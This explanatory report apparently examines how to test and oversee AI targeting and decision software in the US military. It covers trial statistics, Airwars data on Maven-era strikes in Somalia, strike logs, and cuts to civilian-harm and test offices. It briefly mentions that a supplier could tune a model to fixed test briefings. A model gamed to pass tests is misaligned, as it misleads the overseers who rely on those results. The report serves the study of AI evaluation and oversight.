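If software fails each trial with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. If the software passes all *n* trials, they can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than that value.

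| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Twenty clean trials are weak evidence. Software that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of passing all twenty. Even after 300 clean trials, the failure rate could be as high as 1%, or ten failures in a list of 1,000 targets. If one trial fails, the testers need about 473 trials in total to support the same 1% limit.

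DASH 2 used about 20 problems, so even a perfect score would have been compatible with a true failure rate of one problem in seven. The tools produced thousands of solutions, but these provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would, because a tool that ignores cloud will make the same mistake in many of its 300 answers to a problem. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per problem and *ρ* runs from 0, when the answers are unrelated, to 1, when they are all right or all wrong together. With 6,000 answers, 300 per problem and an invented *ρ* of 0.5, the evidence is worth about 40 independent trials. MA-Bench has a similar limit, since its 1,257 requirements come from only ten crises.

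Comparing two groups takes even more people. Suppose officers without software notice 60% of false facts and officers with software notice 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the testers need about 170 officers in each group. With 20 in each, the expected result is that 12 officers without software and 9 with it notice a false fact, a difference that could easily be luck.

Few headquarters can spare 340 officers. A staff that ran 20 trials a week would also need 15 weeks to complete 300, and the supplier might replace the model in the meantime. The software-alone trials can run overnight after every update, so the staff can save its officers for the combined test. It can also pool results with other units that use the same version. The briefings should change from time to time, or the supplier may tune the model to them.

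### US strikes in Somalia

Results from real operations could reveal failures that an exercise misses, but they are harder to interpret. Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths from military operations, published *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) on 18 November 2026. It compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's image-recognition software arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, from which the deaths per strike and the rates of change can be calculated.

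| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.5 times |

Most of the 54 additional deaths reflect the increase in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is also uncertain, because it compares roughly 9 strikes out of 64 with a little over 30 out of 153, and a gap of that size would appear by chance perhaps one time in five.

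Maven could have caused some of the additional strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But in 2017 President Trump also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the requirement that strikes there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

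Trump made the declaration in March 2017, about eight months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. Airwars could partly separate the two causes by comparing those eight months with the months just after December. If strikes had already surged by the summer, the rules would be the more likely explanation.

Strike counts under later presidents also suggest that policy mattered more than software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* gives 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term, 51 during Joe Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Strikes fell by about three-quarters under Biden, even though Maven improved and spread through the armed forces during his presidency. The comparison is rough because the number of American troops in Somalia also changed.

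It is also unclear how much the operators used Maven at first. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) writes that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped them spot people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong. Maven can't have caused a strike while it was disconnected, but its false detections could have misled the operators once they relied on it.

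The official record can't settle the matter. Airwars compiles its figures from military statements, Somali news, photographs and social media, according to The War Horse, an American newsroom that covers the military. Local reports can be wrong, and closer attention after 2017 may have brought more deaths to light. But the military's total is implausibly low. By 2020 US Africa Command had acknowledged killing four civilians in Somalia in more than 13 years. Its internal documents listed seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 in the first half of 2019, according to The Intercept (2020).

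The article on the new study included no response from the Pentagon. A spokesperson for Palantir said Maven's technology was "critical" to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them.

The study makes it harder to claim that Maven reduced civilian deaths, since nobody has produced figures from Somalia that contradict the study's. But it doesn't show that the software increased civilian deaths.

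Shabibi also describes an attack that illustrates why separate tests matter. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said the attack killed his two friends and took off his right arm, and that they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software would have passed a test of its own, because there was a vehicle, but the commander and the software together failed to establish who was in it.

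### Logs and incident reports

The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes in Iraq and Syria used Maven, and its own commands may not always know. In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets there. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars. The strikes killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports. Central Command later said it "did not know" whether Maven had been used in the strike that killed him.

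A log would let an investigator reconstruct such a decision. It needs more than the name of the officer who approved the strike.

| What to record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| Every document and database entry the software received, with dates | Whether a fact was missing, or present and overlooked |
| The instructions, limits and weights in force | Whether anyone had entered the purpose |
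| The model version and its exact output | Whether an update changed the recommendation |
| The screen, including the order of options and any warnings | What the officer could have seen |
| Sources opened, warnings dismissed, and the time of each action | Whether anyone checked |
| The strike number, later damage assessments and reports of harm | What happened afterward |

The log has to keep the output itself, because a language model may answer differently if asked again. Once the Pentagon has removed Claude from its networks, investigators may be unable to rerun it. The log would be highly secret, since it shows what a headquarters knew and planned, so few people should have access to it.

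Software won't log a telephone call or an officer's doubts. In the case of the Chinese ship, a log might show what the chatbot wrote but not why somebody decided to recheck the report. Knowing the reason would help other headquarters copy the check. They would learn it only if somebody wrote an incident report, and people seldom volunteer reports that may end their careers.

CSET's proposed responsible AI officer could collect these reports, including near misses. A good model from civil aviation is the confidential reporting system NASA has run for American pilots and controllers since 1976. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An armed force could similarly protect an analyst who reports a chatbot's mistake before anyone acts on it, while still investigating any strike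 on civilians.

The officer also needs the logs to compare the number of reports with the number of uses. Twelve mistakes in 400 uses is a rate of 3%, while twelve in 40,000 is 0.03%. A unit with many reports may simply be more honest than other units, and a commander who ranks units by their totals will soon receive fewer reports.

### The inspector general's review

Many failures become known only when people outside the military report them. A 2022 Pentagon plan aimed to improve how the department prevents, records and responds to civilian harm. It contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be completed by the end of September 2025. In a May 2026 review, the department's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that the department had fully met none of the objectives.

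Part of the delay predated Hegseth. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee didn't say which offices were mainly responsible for the actions until December 2024. Even so, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Its shared data platform for civilian harm was also on track for first use that October.

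Also in February 2025, senior officials proposed major changes to the program. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the department ended the platform's funding, the committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other work. The inspector general warned that the department might not comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that reviews were underway and rejected the recommendation to plan how to meet the legal requirements. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganization, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

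The loss of the platform matters most for tracing failures, because investigators could have used it as a common place to find reports of harm and match them with the logs of individual strikes. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that after the January attack on Venezuela, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to handle it. The Pentagon referred the group to its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff had shrunk from 40 to nine during 2025. Officials said the center was not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

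The center has developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time a civilian assessment took by 97% in an Army exercise. The report on the exercise apparently gave no measure of accuracy. The assistant would be a good tool to put through a withheld-fact test, because leaving a clinic out of an assessment is worse than taking longer to finish it.

Commanders had wanted to keep the specialists. Central Command warned in early 2025 that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification", according to a memo quoted in ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that the department had more than 150 specialists before the cuts and about two dozen after. A proposal would restore the number to about 70, but Hegseth had not signed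 it by the end of August.

### The test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the military services would judge whether new equipment works in realistic conditions. The services run most of the tests, while the office approves the plans for major programs and reports the results to Congress. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

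In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work, and he expected to save about $300 million a year. The office was overseeing more than 200 programs at the time, which left at least four for each remaining person, managers included. It is unclear how many of the 46 know how to test AI.

The cut mainly weakens the independent check on the services' own tests. This directly affects Maven, which Feinberg promised would be rigorously tested once it became a program of record. The services can still test Maven themselves, but they would be judging a system their own commanders already use every day.
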